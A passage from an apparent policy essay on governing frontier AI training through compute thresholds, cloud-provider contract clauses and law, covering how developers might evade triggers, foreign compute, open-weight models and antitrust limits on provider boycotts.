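The statement also weakens Heim and colleagues' argument about evasion. They reasoned that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. A developer trying to evade a threshold set just above existing models would therefore have to split a new model's training among more than ten providers, and few companies can supply clusters that large. But if a frontier model needs less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the developer can train it with a single provider and stay under the threshold.

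Another possible trigger is a measure of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss does not reflect skills, such as writing code, that models learn in the reinforcement learning that follows. A cloud provider also cannot see the loss, so it would have to rely on the developer or an auditor to report it.

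The model clause avoids much of this problem by counting a company's total spending on compute. A developer may train a strong model cheaply, but it still needs a great deal of compute to run experiments and serve millions of users. The capability test covers a small company that trains a powerful model and keeps it to itself. It is weaker than the spending test because an evaluator must first learn that the model exists.

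### Foreign compute and open-weight models

A developer could also move its training abroad. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight by one country could drive customers and data centers to places with looser rules. Smaller training runs are easier to move because more of the world's data centers can handle them. A contract clause binds only the providers that sign it, but a law could apply to an American developer wherever it trains. Compute the developer used abroad would then count toward the trigger, although the agency might need the auditor to find it.

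The government's main leverage over foreign developers is the supply of chips. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of countries that would get advanced chips only if they adopted similar oversight. The November rule shows that the United States can attach conditions to how a foreign data center uses its chips. A condition requiring safety tests would be much harder to enforce than one based on where a customer has its headquarters, and it would give other countries more reason to buy chips elsewhere.

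Open-weight models are even harder to cover by contract, because anyone can run one on rented chips and the provider cannot tell which model it is. The clause could require a large American developer to test a model before publishing it, but it could do nothing about a Chinese model already on the internet or a small company that removes a model's safeguards with far less than $500 million of compute.

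### Competition law

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could try to set up such a system without Congress by agreeing to deny compute to any developer that failed a safety test. But competitors would then be agreeing to shut out a customer that is also a rival, and antitrust law is especially strict about group boycotts. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that even sharing data to catch a developer that splits its training among several providers could create antitrust problems. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

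A law would reduce that risk if the agency set the standard, collected the data from each provider separately and decided every case itself. The law would not remove the advantage of developers with their own data centers. An inspector can order Google to stop training a model, but Google's staff would have to switch off the chips. Anthropic's cloud providers could switch off the chips Anthropic uses without its cooperation.
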